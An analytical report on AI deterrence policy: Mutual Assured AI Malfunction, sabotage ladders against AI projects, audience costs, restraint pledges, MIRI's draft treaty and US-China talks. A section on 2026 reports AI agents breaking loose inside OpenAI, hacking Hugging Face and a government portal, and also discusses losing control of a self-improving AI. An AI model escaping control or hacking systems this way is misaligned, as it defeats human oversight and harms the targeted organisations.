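# The first government declaration of an AI deterrence threshold: its likely form and venue

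## AI deterrence and why a government might declare a threshold

An AI deterrence threshold is a point in the development or use of artificial intelligence beyond which a state says or implies that it will act against a rival. Governments have long issued such warnings about nuclear and chemical weapons, but no public record up to early December 2026 shows a government issuing one about AI. Strategists have argued over the idea since March 2025, when three American authors proposed that great powers could hold back each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Most of that argument is about whether such threats would work. A narrower question is what form a public declaration would take (a threat, a promise of restraint or a shared ban) and where it would appear (in a speech, a doctrine document, a joint statement or a law).

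### Deterrence and declaratory policy

Deterrence means persuading another state not to do something by making it expect to lose more than it gains. The red line is the act that would trigger a response. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, lists seven conditions for deterrence. The rival must have no way to get what it wants without crossing the line. The deterring state must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. The rival must believe that the state could carry out its threat and that it would, despite the harm to itself. The threatened loss must outweigh the likely gain, and the rival's leaders must actually be weighing losses and gains.

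Abecassis also separates denial from punishment. A state deters by denial when it makes the unwanted act likely to fail, for instance by arming an ally against invasion. It deters by punishment when it threatens harm elsewhere, such as through sanctions, so that a rival would end up worse off even if the act succeeded. Wrecking a rival's AI project is denial, while attacking something unrelated to AI is punishment. Strategists often consider denial less escalatory, provided it works.

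Declaratory policy is what a government says publicly about when and how it would use force or other coercion, as distinct from what it plans or does. In their April 2025 article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as a declaration that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

Such policy can be exact or deliberately vague. A policy of strategic ambiguity leaves unclear whether, when or how a state would respond, and US policy on Taiwan is the standard example. Washington does not commit itself to fight for the island. Abecassis describes the implicit red line as a large-scale Chinese attack, and the implied response includes possible military intervention and severe economic penalties. Beijing can guess fairly well what would trigger a response but cannot be sure how far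 it would go, and Washington remains free to decide at the time.

An uncertain threat can still frighten an adversary. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the Bloomberg columnist Andreas Kluth recalls how the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling explained this. Schelling imagined two adversaries in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to burn the room down, since both would die, but each can make a fire more likely.

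### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the proposal at the centre of the debate, applies this thinking to AI projects. It describes a standoff in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect rivals to sabotage the project before it finishes. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

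Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states, which tolerate many military disadvantages, would find a rival's superintelligence intolerable. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and distinguish two degrees of advantage that its owner might gain. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state overpower others while nuclear deterrence stayed in place. A cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure might be enough. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn nuclear deterrence too. An AI that could find submarines in a "transparent ocean", locate mobile missile launchers or run a near-perfect missile defence would leave other nuclear powers with no assured way to retaliate.

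The most likely route there, in their account, is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI research and development runs with no human researchers in the loop. In their example, one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed is copied 10,000 times. Even if all the copies together only speed up progress tenfold, they fit a decade of AI development into a year, and an initial lead of a few months could become a gap that the rival never closes. The state in charge might also lose control of the AI, so a rival has reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails in this way. They note that US officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s because of a weaker version of the same fear.

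Hendrycks and colleagues sketch an example ladder of responses, from the mildest to the most dangerous.

| Step | What a state would do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spy on AI developers' workplace messages, devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), quietly degrade training runs, make chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Attack data centres or the power plants that supply them, delete code |
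| Physical strikes | Hit data centres or their power plants with weapons |
| Broader hostilities | Attack many data centres at once, threaten assets unrelated to AI |

They think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, and in an appendix they deny advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities. They claim instead that states already have the means and motive for such attacks. They also think fortification offers little protection, because an underground data centre can take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could strike throughout construction.

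Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM needs no lengthy treaty negotiations, only that states collectively recognise the situation they are in. But they also tell AI powers to "clarify the escalation ladder", and they want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. That standard is demanding, because each side must know the other's position and also know that the other knows its own. They class defining thresholds and signalling intent as "wicked" problems, with no clean technical solution. They do not ask for a public announcement. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, Hendrycks suggested official talks, unofficial expert dialogues and confidence-building measures, all of which governments can conduct quietly.

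The nuclear comparison has a limit, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts into a formula. A nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is the up-front cost. Leave I aside. With an even chance of success the prize must exceed D, and with a one-in-ten chance it must exceed nine times D. Submarines and hardened silos push π toward zero, so that no prize is big enough and waiting is safe. In a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people across the board) the paper's model has no such protection, because the loser keeps nothing to retaliate with.

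In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from MAD because it relies on stopping a project beforehand rather than retaliating after an attack. They therefore reject criticism that holds MAIM to MAD's standards. But a threat that has to take effect before the rival finishes depends heavily on knowing when the rival is close, and critics have focused on that difficulty.

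### Objections and replies

AI improves in increments, which are harder to recognize than a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing" problem, in which a state advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. They ask where China would draw the line if the United States edged toward superintelligence. Abecassis adds that a line at fully automated AI research would come about as late as possible, leaving hardly any time to react. An earlier line would catch ordinary work, since a model that writes better software than its predecessors will probably also be better at AI research. Developers can also raise a model's abilities after training, in ways they do not fully foresee.

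Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a line, which is recursion. If a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation on its own, they argue, disruption would clearly be warranted. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. US generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the American power grid, though nobody has defined "sufficiently". Their example is weaker than it looks, because rivals may have held back for other reasons. Still, the general point seems right, and they sensibly concede that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not shape a rival's expectations. If early misunderstandings persist, the rival would learn from the first acts of sabotage that it had crossed a line.

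Even a well-defined threshold is useless to a government that cannot tell whether a rival has crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold develops this point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary for AI Frontiers. Spies and satellites can track chips, computing power and data centres, but a new algorithm leaves little trace. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials with R1, a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than American frontier systems. Arnold worries that Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing scheme, mistake it for a dash to superintelligence and attack, or that it might miss a real breakthrough. Each side knows that the other may act on a guess, which gives both a reason to act first.

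An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute says there is no way to detect superintelligence comparable to the air sampling that revealed the first Soviet nuclear test. British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters after that test, and even then some senior officials in Washington would not believe the result.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They say that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough for a rival to disrupt it, and that inspections could make the lines clearer over time. This is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it is less help to a government that has to detect a violation now. Abecassis had already pointed out that the plan is circular, because states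 are supposed to secure inspections by threatening sabotage but need the inspections to know when to carry it out. Detection may also be harder for the United States than for China. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects that weak security at American labs will let China follow their technical work, while Arnold's AI Frontiers article rates Chinese labs as much harder to penetrate.

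Even if a state sees its rival cross the line, sabotage may only slow the rival's project. Developers who discover a corrupted training run can return to an earlier saved version. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, likely hit only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. He has also taken part in tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other and both kept going, though he calls this a limited sample. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND argue that a state that halts its programme out of fear loses about as much as one whose programme is attacked, so it might as well risk continuing.

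Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is useful. A state that races under threat has to spend heavily on protecting its project, money it then cannot spend on research. Threats aimed specifically at the recursion may steer the state toward safer methods. If it hardens its sites and refuses inspection through several rounds of escalation, they write, others "could then justifiably consider sober next steps". They do not specify these steps, but the only plausible candidate seems to be the broader punishment that Abecassis considers both necessary for a potent threat and far more dangerous.

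Delaney has estimated the probability of each step in a scenario where the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He gives a probability of about 70 per cent that China expects a near-total loss of power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, he gives 60 per cent that Chinese action delays American AI by at least six months, and then another 60 per cent that Washington backs down. Multiplied together, these give roughly 25 per cent for the whole sequence. Delaney presents the figures as his own judgements, but they suggest that a careful sceptic still takes the threat seriously. Scholars had not settled the matter by October 2026, when *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cited both the proposal and its critics.

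### What a public declaration would add, and its price

If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that MAIM is already the default, a government could leave it unstated, but an unstated deterrent is hard to distinguish from none. Abecassis asks why, apart from export controls, no one has yet observed threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress. With a public statement, a government would at least tell its rival that a line exists and roughly what would happen if the rival crossed it.

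A public declaration could also change what is seen as normal. Wildeford and Delaney observe that training an AI model is currently considered legitimate business, while firing missiles at a data centre is considered unacceptable. A state that had announced its threshold in advance could present later action as enforcement of a known rule. A public declaration would also reach allies, company boards and the investors who pay for data centres, whom a diplomatic channel misses. That matters in the United States, where private firms make many of the key decisions.

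A public threat is also harder to drop, because a leader who makes one and doesn't carry it out suffers political damage, known as an audience cost. A rival who can see that cost has more reason to believe the threat. The effect depends on the declaring government's record. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little action, so Washington might take another one as a bluff.

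The same audience cost is the main disadvantage for the declaring government. Evidence about a foreign AI project will rarely be conclusive, for the reasons Arnold gives, so a leader who has publicly named a line may have to either attack without being sure it was crossed or back down in public. Justifying an attack could mean releasing intelligence that exposes its sources. A rival can also learn from a precise line how much it can do safely.

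A Chinese declaration might push Washington toward an alternative strategy that Wildeford and Delaney describe, in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardens its data centres and hides its progress. The two governments would then have made opposing public commitments, leaving them less room to give way than if they had kept quiet.

A declaration would create an awkward domestic problem for Washington. Hendrycks and Khoja say most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and the leading American firms are among them. If the US government called a rival's recursion intolerable, it would have to restrain its own companies or explain why the rule applies only to other countries.

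A declaration might even make rivals more interested in superintelligence. The Modern War Institute essay advises American officials to temper sweeping claims about AI wonder weapons, because they could feed an arms competition. A threat to attack over superintelligence implies such a claim. Delaney reports that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. An American ultimatum could change their minds. Some advisers would rather prepare and say nothing. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Shapira asked Jeremie Harris of the firm Gladstone AI about readying bombs for rogue data centres, and Harris answered that "certain things don't have to be said".

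### Why the question became practical in 2026

In 2025 this was mostly an argument about future systems, but the events of 2026 gave governments more immediate reasons to consider thresholds. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post by campaigners against superintelligence, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that by March the AI company Anthropic had a model, Mythos, with the hacking ability of a nation state. They add that in May agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, began breaking loose inside OpenAI, and that by July they were hacking other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *When AI Takes Control of Weapons Systems*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, reports that an OpenAI agent also attacked an Australian government portal and that swarms of agents tried to enter secure areas in the United States. It also mentions the communication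 channel on AI that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to that autumn. These accounts describe agents acting on their own, not a rival's bid for dominance, but a government that finds foreign agents in its networks may struggle to tell an accident from an attack. The recursion also looks closer. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research. According to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited that prospect and the Hugging Face attack when he called for slower development. *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, urged Xi and Trump to set "hard red lines" on self-improving models.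 In Washington, Trump's new Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do about advanced AI. Its task reportedly includes how the government should respond to AI incidents, Wasinger and Yang (2026) write in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*.

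## Threat, restraint pledge or shared prohibition

A government could announce an AI threshold through a threat against a rival, a restraint pledge (a promise about its own conduct, with no threat attached), or a shared prohibition (a limit that two or more states accept for themselves and each other). Only the threat is a deterrence declaration in the strict sense, because it specifies both a line and a consequence for the state that crosses it. The other two count in a broader sense. All three can use the same line, and the invented sentences below each draw it at a version of the intelligence recursion, AI research that runs without human researchers.

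| Framing | Invented model sentence | Whose conduct it limits | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | "If another state lets AI systems develop their own successors without human control, we will disable the facilities it uses." | The rival's | The speaker attacks, or backs down in public |
| Restraint pledge | "We will not let any developer in our country hand AI research over to AI systems." | The speaker's | The speaker loses trust, and others may drop their own restraint |
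| Shared prohibition | "Each party will ban AI research without human control on its territory and admit the other's inspectors." | That of every state that signs | Whatever the parties agreed, from a complaint to the use of force |

### Threats and the price of backing down

Carrying out a threat of sabotage would hurt the state that made it, so a rival has reason to doubt the threat. Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on security commitments, credits Thomas Schelling with the standard answer from the 1950s, that a state can make a commitment more credible by tying its own hands. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compares this with a second method, sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by creating audience costs, which they suffer only if they fail to follow through. They sink costs by spending money in advance, for instance to mobilise troops, and cannot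 recover it whatever happens next. A president who names an AI red line on television is tying hands, while a government that builds a cyber force to disable foreign data centres is sinking costs.

An example with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that sabotaging a rival's project would cost the declaring government 60, counting retaliation, lost trade and diplomatic damage, and that letting the project pass would cost it 50. If it has said nothing in public, it does better by letting the project pass, and a rival who knows this can ignore its hints. Now suppose that it has made a public threat, and that backing down would cost it a further amount A. It will carry out the threat only if

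60 < 50 + A

so the threat is credible only if A is more than 10.

The rival has its own sum to do. It gains 40 if it continues undisturbed, loses 100 if the other side sabotages it, and gets nothing if it stops. If p is the chance it assigns to sabotage, continuing is worth

40(1 − p) − 100p = 40 − 140p

This falls below zero once p exceeds 40/140, or about 29 per cent. A rival can therefore be deterred even if it thinks sabotage is unlikely, which helps to explain why vague threats work.

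But p also depends on the chance that the declaring government detects the crossing. If its spies would detect a crossing half the time, the rival is deterred only if it expects the government to act in at least 57 per cent of the cases they detect. If they would detect one only a quarter of the time, the rival goes ahead even if it is certain that detection would lead to sabotage, so no audience cost can deter it.

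Sunk costs work differently because they don't change which option the government prefers. If it spends 20 on cyber forces that leave the cost of sabotage unchanged, it has lost the 20 whether it attacks or not, and it still prefers to let the project pass by a margin of 10. The spending can only help by convincing the rival that the government cares more than it appeared to, and a bluffer might spend the same amount. A bluffer who stands to lose 50 would spend almost 50 to scare the rival off. A government that really would sabotage the project, at a cost of 60, would spend almost 60 to avoid having to. It could therefore distinguish itself from the bluffer only by spending between 50 and 60.

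Preparation works better if it reduces what the government would lose by attacking. If the new forces cut the loss from sabotage from 60 to 45, the government would rather attack than let the project proceed, with or without a speech. But this deters the rival only if the rival knows about it. A state can parade tanks, but if it reveals a hidden way into a rival's data centre, the rival will close it. An AI threat therefore has to rely more than most on public statements, and political scientists disagree about how effective those are.

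### Doubts about audience costs

*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) examines crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and finds hardly any leaders whom audience costs constrained. It gives four reasons. Leaders think it imprudent to commit themselves with no way out. Voters care more about a policy's outcome than about whether it matches what the leader said. Voters also care about national honour whether or not anyone has made a threat. And authoritarian governments that receive democratic threats do not see them as audience-cost theory requires. The paper finds no case in which a dovish public punished a leader merely for failing to carry out a threat.

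A study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no case in which a threat committed a leader to something he was not already committed to. Leaders preferred to warn of "grave consequences" and leave the time, place and trigger open. Those who did issue a clear ultimatum had almost always decided to fight already, and some wanted a justification for attacking. A rival that knew this history might take a very precise AI ultimatum as a sign that an attack was coming.

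Vague wording also gives a leader excuses for not carrying out a threat. Snyder and Borghard list the usual ones: the threat did not cover what the opponent did, a concession elsewhere made action unnecessary, or a minor measure had already fulfilled the threat. The first excuse would be unusually easy to make about AI. As long as a few human researchers still sign off on experiments in a rival's laboratory, a leader can claim that the recursion has not begun. In the example, A would probably be small and might not reach 10.

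The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in a 2012 article on great-power crises. In a reply, *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, Slantchev (2012) summarizes Trachtenberg as claiming that democratic leaders avoid statements that would commit them, that opponents ignore such commitments when leaders do make them, and that other factors better explain how crises end. Slantchev largely accepts the first claim and accepts the third for many crises, but he points out that the first two are in tension. If opponents are right to ignore public commitments because they are worthless, it is hard to see why leaders try so hard to avoid them.

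Slantchev also finds counterexamples in Trachtenberg's own cases. In 1911 the German minister Kiderlen deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling over Morocco, and his government suffered heavy political damage at home for what looked like a humiliating retreat. In 1878 even tsarist Russia came under pressure from public opinion. He adds that the original theory does not restrict audience costs to democracies. A Chinese leader might therefore also find it hard to back down from a public threat over AI.

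Other studies offer more support for the theory. Trager and Vavreck found in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that a president's choice of words directly affects the size of the audience cost. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament and found that both tied hands and sunk costs changed how resolved a leader seemed to them. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* statistically estimates audience costs for individual countries. It finds that a country with higher audience costs starts more disputes because it expects to stand firm and its opponent to back down, but that higher audience costs would make the world more peaceful overall because potential opponents would start fewer disputes.

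Survey answers may differ from decisions made in a crisis. The historical record is also hard to interpret, because leaders who fear a heavy penalty for bluffing will not bluff, so the penalty never appears. A reasonable reading is that audience costs exist but that leaders seldom let them grow large. Most people would cite Barack Obama's unenforced red line on Syrian chemical weapons as a counterexample. A small penalty is enough to make a government act when it is almost willing to do so anyway, as in the example, but not when it has strong reasons not to carry out its threat.

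Slantchev cites work by Shuhei Kurizaki on public threats that make conceding more damaging for the opponent, an effect the example has so far left out. Suppose the rival's leaders would lose 30 at home by giving in to a public ultimatum. They will stop only if continuing looks worse than −30, which requires p to exceed 70/140, or 50 per cent. A private warning would leave the required p at 29 per cent, but it would expose the issuing government to less embarrassment if it backed down. Going public makes sense only if it raises the rival's estimate of p by more than it raises the required p.

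### Restraint pledges since 1964

Unlike a state that makes a threat, a state that makes a restraint pledge does not need to detect anything abroad, but other states must be able to see that it is keeping the pledge. Three earlier pledges, on nuclear, biological and anti-satellite weapons, had very different results.

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China declared that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons in any circumstances. It also proposed a summit of all countries to discuss abolishing them, and suggested that countries first promise not to use them. No general agreement followed. The Soviet Union made a similar pledge in 1982, Russia abandoned it in 1993, and in 1994 Russia and China promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. The United States has never made the pledge, and during the Cold War NATO relied on the option of using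 nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union invaded Europe. China's rivals could easily discount its promise, because in 1964 China had conducted only one successful test and would have lost any nuclear exchange, so it gave up very little. They also had no way to verify that China intended to keep the promise, and a leader could reverse it in minutes.

Richard Nixon's announcement of 25 November 1969 went further. He renounced biological weapons altogether, confined American research to defensive work such as immunisation, and asked the Defense Department for plans to dispose of the existing stocks. The United States then destroyed the stocks, which made the renunciation a sunk cost as well as a promise, in Fearon's terms. Nixon also backed the principles of a treaty that Britain had already drafted, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans developing,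 producing and stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, as Russia's president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former senior manager in the programme, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans were hiding their work more carefully. Nixon's pledge helped to produce a treaty but did not convince the most important rival, even though the United States had destroyed its weapons. A government that promised not to run an AI recursion would have less evidence to offer, because it would have no stockpile to destroy and a foreign observer cannot easily tell an idle data centre from one that has moved its work elsewhere.

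The third pledge concerned an act that other countries can detect with good radar. On 18 April 2022 Vice-President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of "direct-ascent" anti-satellite missiles, which fly from the Earth's surface to the target without entering orbit. Five months earlier a Russian test had scattered more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against and India abstained; they were the only other countries that had destroyed a satellite in this way. The resolution was not binding, so the result was a widely shared norm that the other states with these weapons had not accepted.

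Whether other states follow a restraint pledge seems to depend on how much they would have to give up. Military planners doubted that germ weapons were useful, and most of the countries that voted for the satellite resolution had no anti-satellite missiles to test. Nuclear first use was harder to give up because NATO's strategy relied on it. An AI pledge aimed at the recursion would resemble the nuclear case. MIRI analysts who favour a worldwide halt estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone. Washington would lose its lead, and Beijing would have little reason to follow.

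A rival may see an AI pledge by the leading state as an attempt to freeze everyone in place, and a pledge by a state that is behind as a promise not to do something it can't yet do. China's 1964 pledge could be seen in the second way. A government that wanted to avoid both suspicions would do better to renounce a use of AI that nobody much wants, such as letting it control nuclear weapons, the subject of the understanding that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in Lima in 2024.

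### Shared prohibitions and the states outside them

A shared prohibition works if each party can check that the others are complying. Until it can, each will suspect the others of cheating. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies Fearon's distinction to such institutions, which states may join either to bind themselves or to show their intentions by accepting the burdens of joining. An AI ban would need some of both, since a government gives up very little by signing alone.

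The best-known demand for a shared prohibition is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the United Nations in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Over 300 prominent people have signed, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. Dan Hendrycks, lead author of the sabotage proposal, also signed, so he evidently does not see deterrence and prohibition as alternatives.

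The campaign gives examples of lines without endorsing any. One would prohibit AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". This is close to the recursion, but the exception for authorised systems leaves a large gap. A company whose directors had approved a fully automated research programme could say it had human authorisation, and a rival state would fear that programme just as much as an unauthorised one.

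For enforcement, the organisers propose a treaty, national regulators who would license developers and punish violations at home, and an international inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They do not say what should happen to a state that refuses to join, so a text along these lines would contain no deterrent threat.

Governments have shown interest without committing themselves. The organisers report contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries and workshops with representatives from the European Union, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is on that list, and by the end of July 2026 the organisers had named no government that had adopted the call. They had hoped that states would endorse some first red lines at India's AI summit in February 2026. In July, Global Partners Digital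 (2026), a digital rights group, was still urging governments to commit to red lines. The group proposes red lines on practices such as mass biometric surveillance and predictive policing. These concern how a state treats its citizens, so a rival would learn nothing about superintelligence from such commitments.

Meeting the 2026 deadline would also lead to talks, not a ban. The final step in the organisers' plan for that year is either a General Assembly resolution that invites negotiations or a ministerial statement that opens them.

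MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is much more specific. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China whose members would neither build superintelligence nor let anyone on their territory build it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they base the limits on the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

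- Above 10²⁴ operations, training would be illegal. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve a training run on the spot.
- Below 10²², developers could train as they liked.

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 for all 16 in 2025) would have to sit in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a violator could not get far on unmonitored hardware. Better algorithms would weaken these limits. The drafters estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, so after three years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 27 times as many today. They would therefore also ban research into more efficient training.

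The same training run can serve many purposes, which is a problem for any AI threshold. To address this, the parties would assume under Article II that any unauthorised training above the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence. A government that discovered such a run would not have to prove what the other side had intended.

States that stayed outside would face three kinds of pressure. Members would deny them AI chips and the means of making them. The draft also encourages, but does not require, members to spy on them for signs of dangerous work. Article XII would allow any member with credible evidence of a project to take "Protective Actions" against it, whether or not the state responsible had signed. These include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council would have to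 come first. The attacking state would publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it would stop, and other members would agree not to treat a measured attack as a provocation.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty could leave all this unstated, as similar agreements often do. They spell it out because they think the agreement depends on deterrence. For its members, the draft is a shared prohibition with penalties they have accepted in advance. Non-members have not accepted those penalties, and under the general law of treaties two states cannot impose obligations on a third without its consent. The drafters rely instead on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which they believe may cover pre-emptive action. Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and many governments reject that broad a reading. If Russia or India declined to join, Article XII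 would look to them like a threat from the two strongest AI powers.

The draft is weakest in disputes between the United States and China. The Executive Council, which would at first include only those two countries, would decide by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had broken the rules. A member could still take protective action alone, and the Council would review it only afterwards. If the United States suspected China of a violation, it would have to decide alone whether to attack, as it would under MAIM, though it would at least have chip registers and inspectors' reports to inform its decision.

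The proposal has little political support so far. In the shorter version presented at a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues judge that as of mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt, and they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They also concede that the treaty would give up America's technological lead. Beijing might therefore welcome the offer but question why the leading state was making it.

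### Declarations that mix the framings

MIRI's draft combines a prohibition with a threat, and older declarations often mixed types of commitment too. A promise not to use nuclear weapons first is also a threat of retaliation, because it leaves the state free to use them second. In 1969 Nixon gave up biological weapons unconditionally, but he only reaffirmed that the United States would not use lethal chemical weapons first, so it could still answer a chemical attack in kind.

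An AI declaration could put all three framings into one sentence. A hypothetical version might read: "We will not let AI systems in our country develop their own successors without human control; we invite every state to accept the same limit; and we will treat any state that exceeds it as a danger to our security." The first clause is a restraint pledge, the second proposes a shared prohibition, and the third is a threat, though it does not commit the government to any particular response.

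Such a text would be easier to defend than a bare ultimatum, because the government would be asking others to accept only what it had already accepted itself. The rival could also test it. Beijing could answer an American declaration by asking to inspect American laboratories, and a refusal would discredit the first clause and make the third look like the real message. The wording also leaves open whether the government would keep its pledge if the rival declined the invitation. A government that meant to stop only if others did would have to say so, and its rival could then reasonably treat the pledge as an opening bid.

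## Joint statements by the United States and China

The United States and China are the obvious pair to declare a shared prohibition. Their presidents have discussed limits on AI at summits since 2023. The talks have produced one clear understanding, about nuclear weapons, and several vaguer ones. Neither government said in any of them how it would respond to a state that crossed a threshold.

How two governments record an agreement affects how far it binds them. In a joint statement, both endorse the same text. A readout is one government's own account of a meeting, and that government can leave out whatever it dislikes. Officials sometimes negotiate a sentence and print it in both readouts, so the two governments share that wording without issuing a joint document. A remark by one official about what the other side accepted is weaker still, because the other side may never confirm it. On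 AI, the United States and China have relied on readouts and remarks, and they do not appear to have issued any text that both adopted.

### From three Western pledges to Lima

The nuclear understanding grew out of promises that three Western governments made about their own weapons in 2022. In June Britain promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control, however it used AI. That summer the United States, Britain and France made a similar joint commitment in a paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In October the United States promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The three governments gave up little by making these pledges, since none had announced any plan to let a computer order a launch.

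Washington then tried to bring in China. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. According to the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo, observers expected them to announce a channel for talks or guidelines to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Both leaders acknowledged the dangers of AI in military and nuclear operations, but a senior White House official told reporters that they needed more talks before issuing a joint text. The timing was poor because Washington had tightened restrictions on chip exports to China less than a month earlier. Folha also described a Chinese perception that joining such an initiative might delay further controls, which, if right, means Beijing saw a nuclear commitment partly as a way to protect its access to chips.

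China still took part in some AI diplomacy. That same month it endorsed the Bletchley declaration, a broad statement on AI safety from a summit in Britain. But it did not join an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 36 countries had signed.

Biden and Xi authorised talks between officials, which opened in Geneva in May 2024. Earlier that month Paul Dean, a State Department official, had publicly invited China and Russia to match the Western nuclear pledge. Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese side dismissed the Americans' worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls. The two governments then published separate accounts, in which the Americans reported raising China's misuse of AI and the Chinese reported objecting to American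 restrictions.

Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, with about two months left in Biden's term, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later told the Los Angeles Times that the understanding was "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two countries could do something about AI at all. He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found them uninterested.

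### Comparing the Lima readouts

The two governments published separate readouts of the Lima meeting. The readouts match almost phrase for phrase on AI but differ on technology more broadly.

| Subject | White House readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | The leaders see a need to address its risks, make it safer and cooperate internationally | The same |
| Nuclear weapons | Humans should keep control over the decision to use them | The same |
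| Military AI | The two countries should develop it prudently and responsibly | The same |
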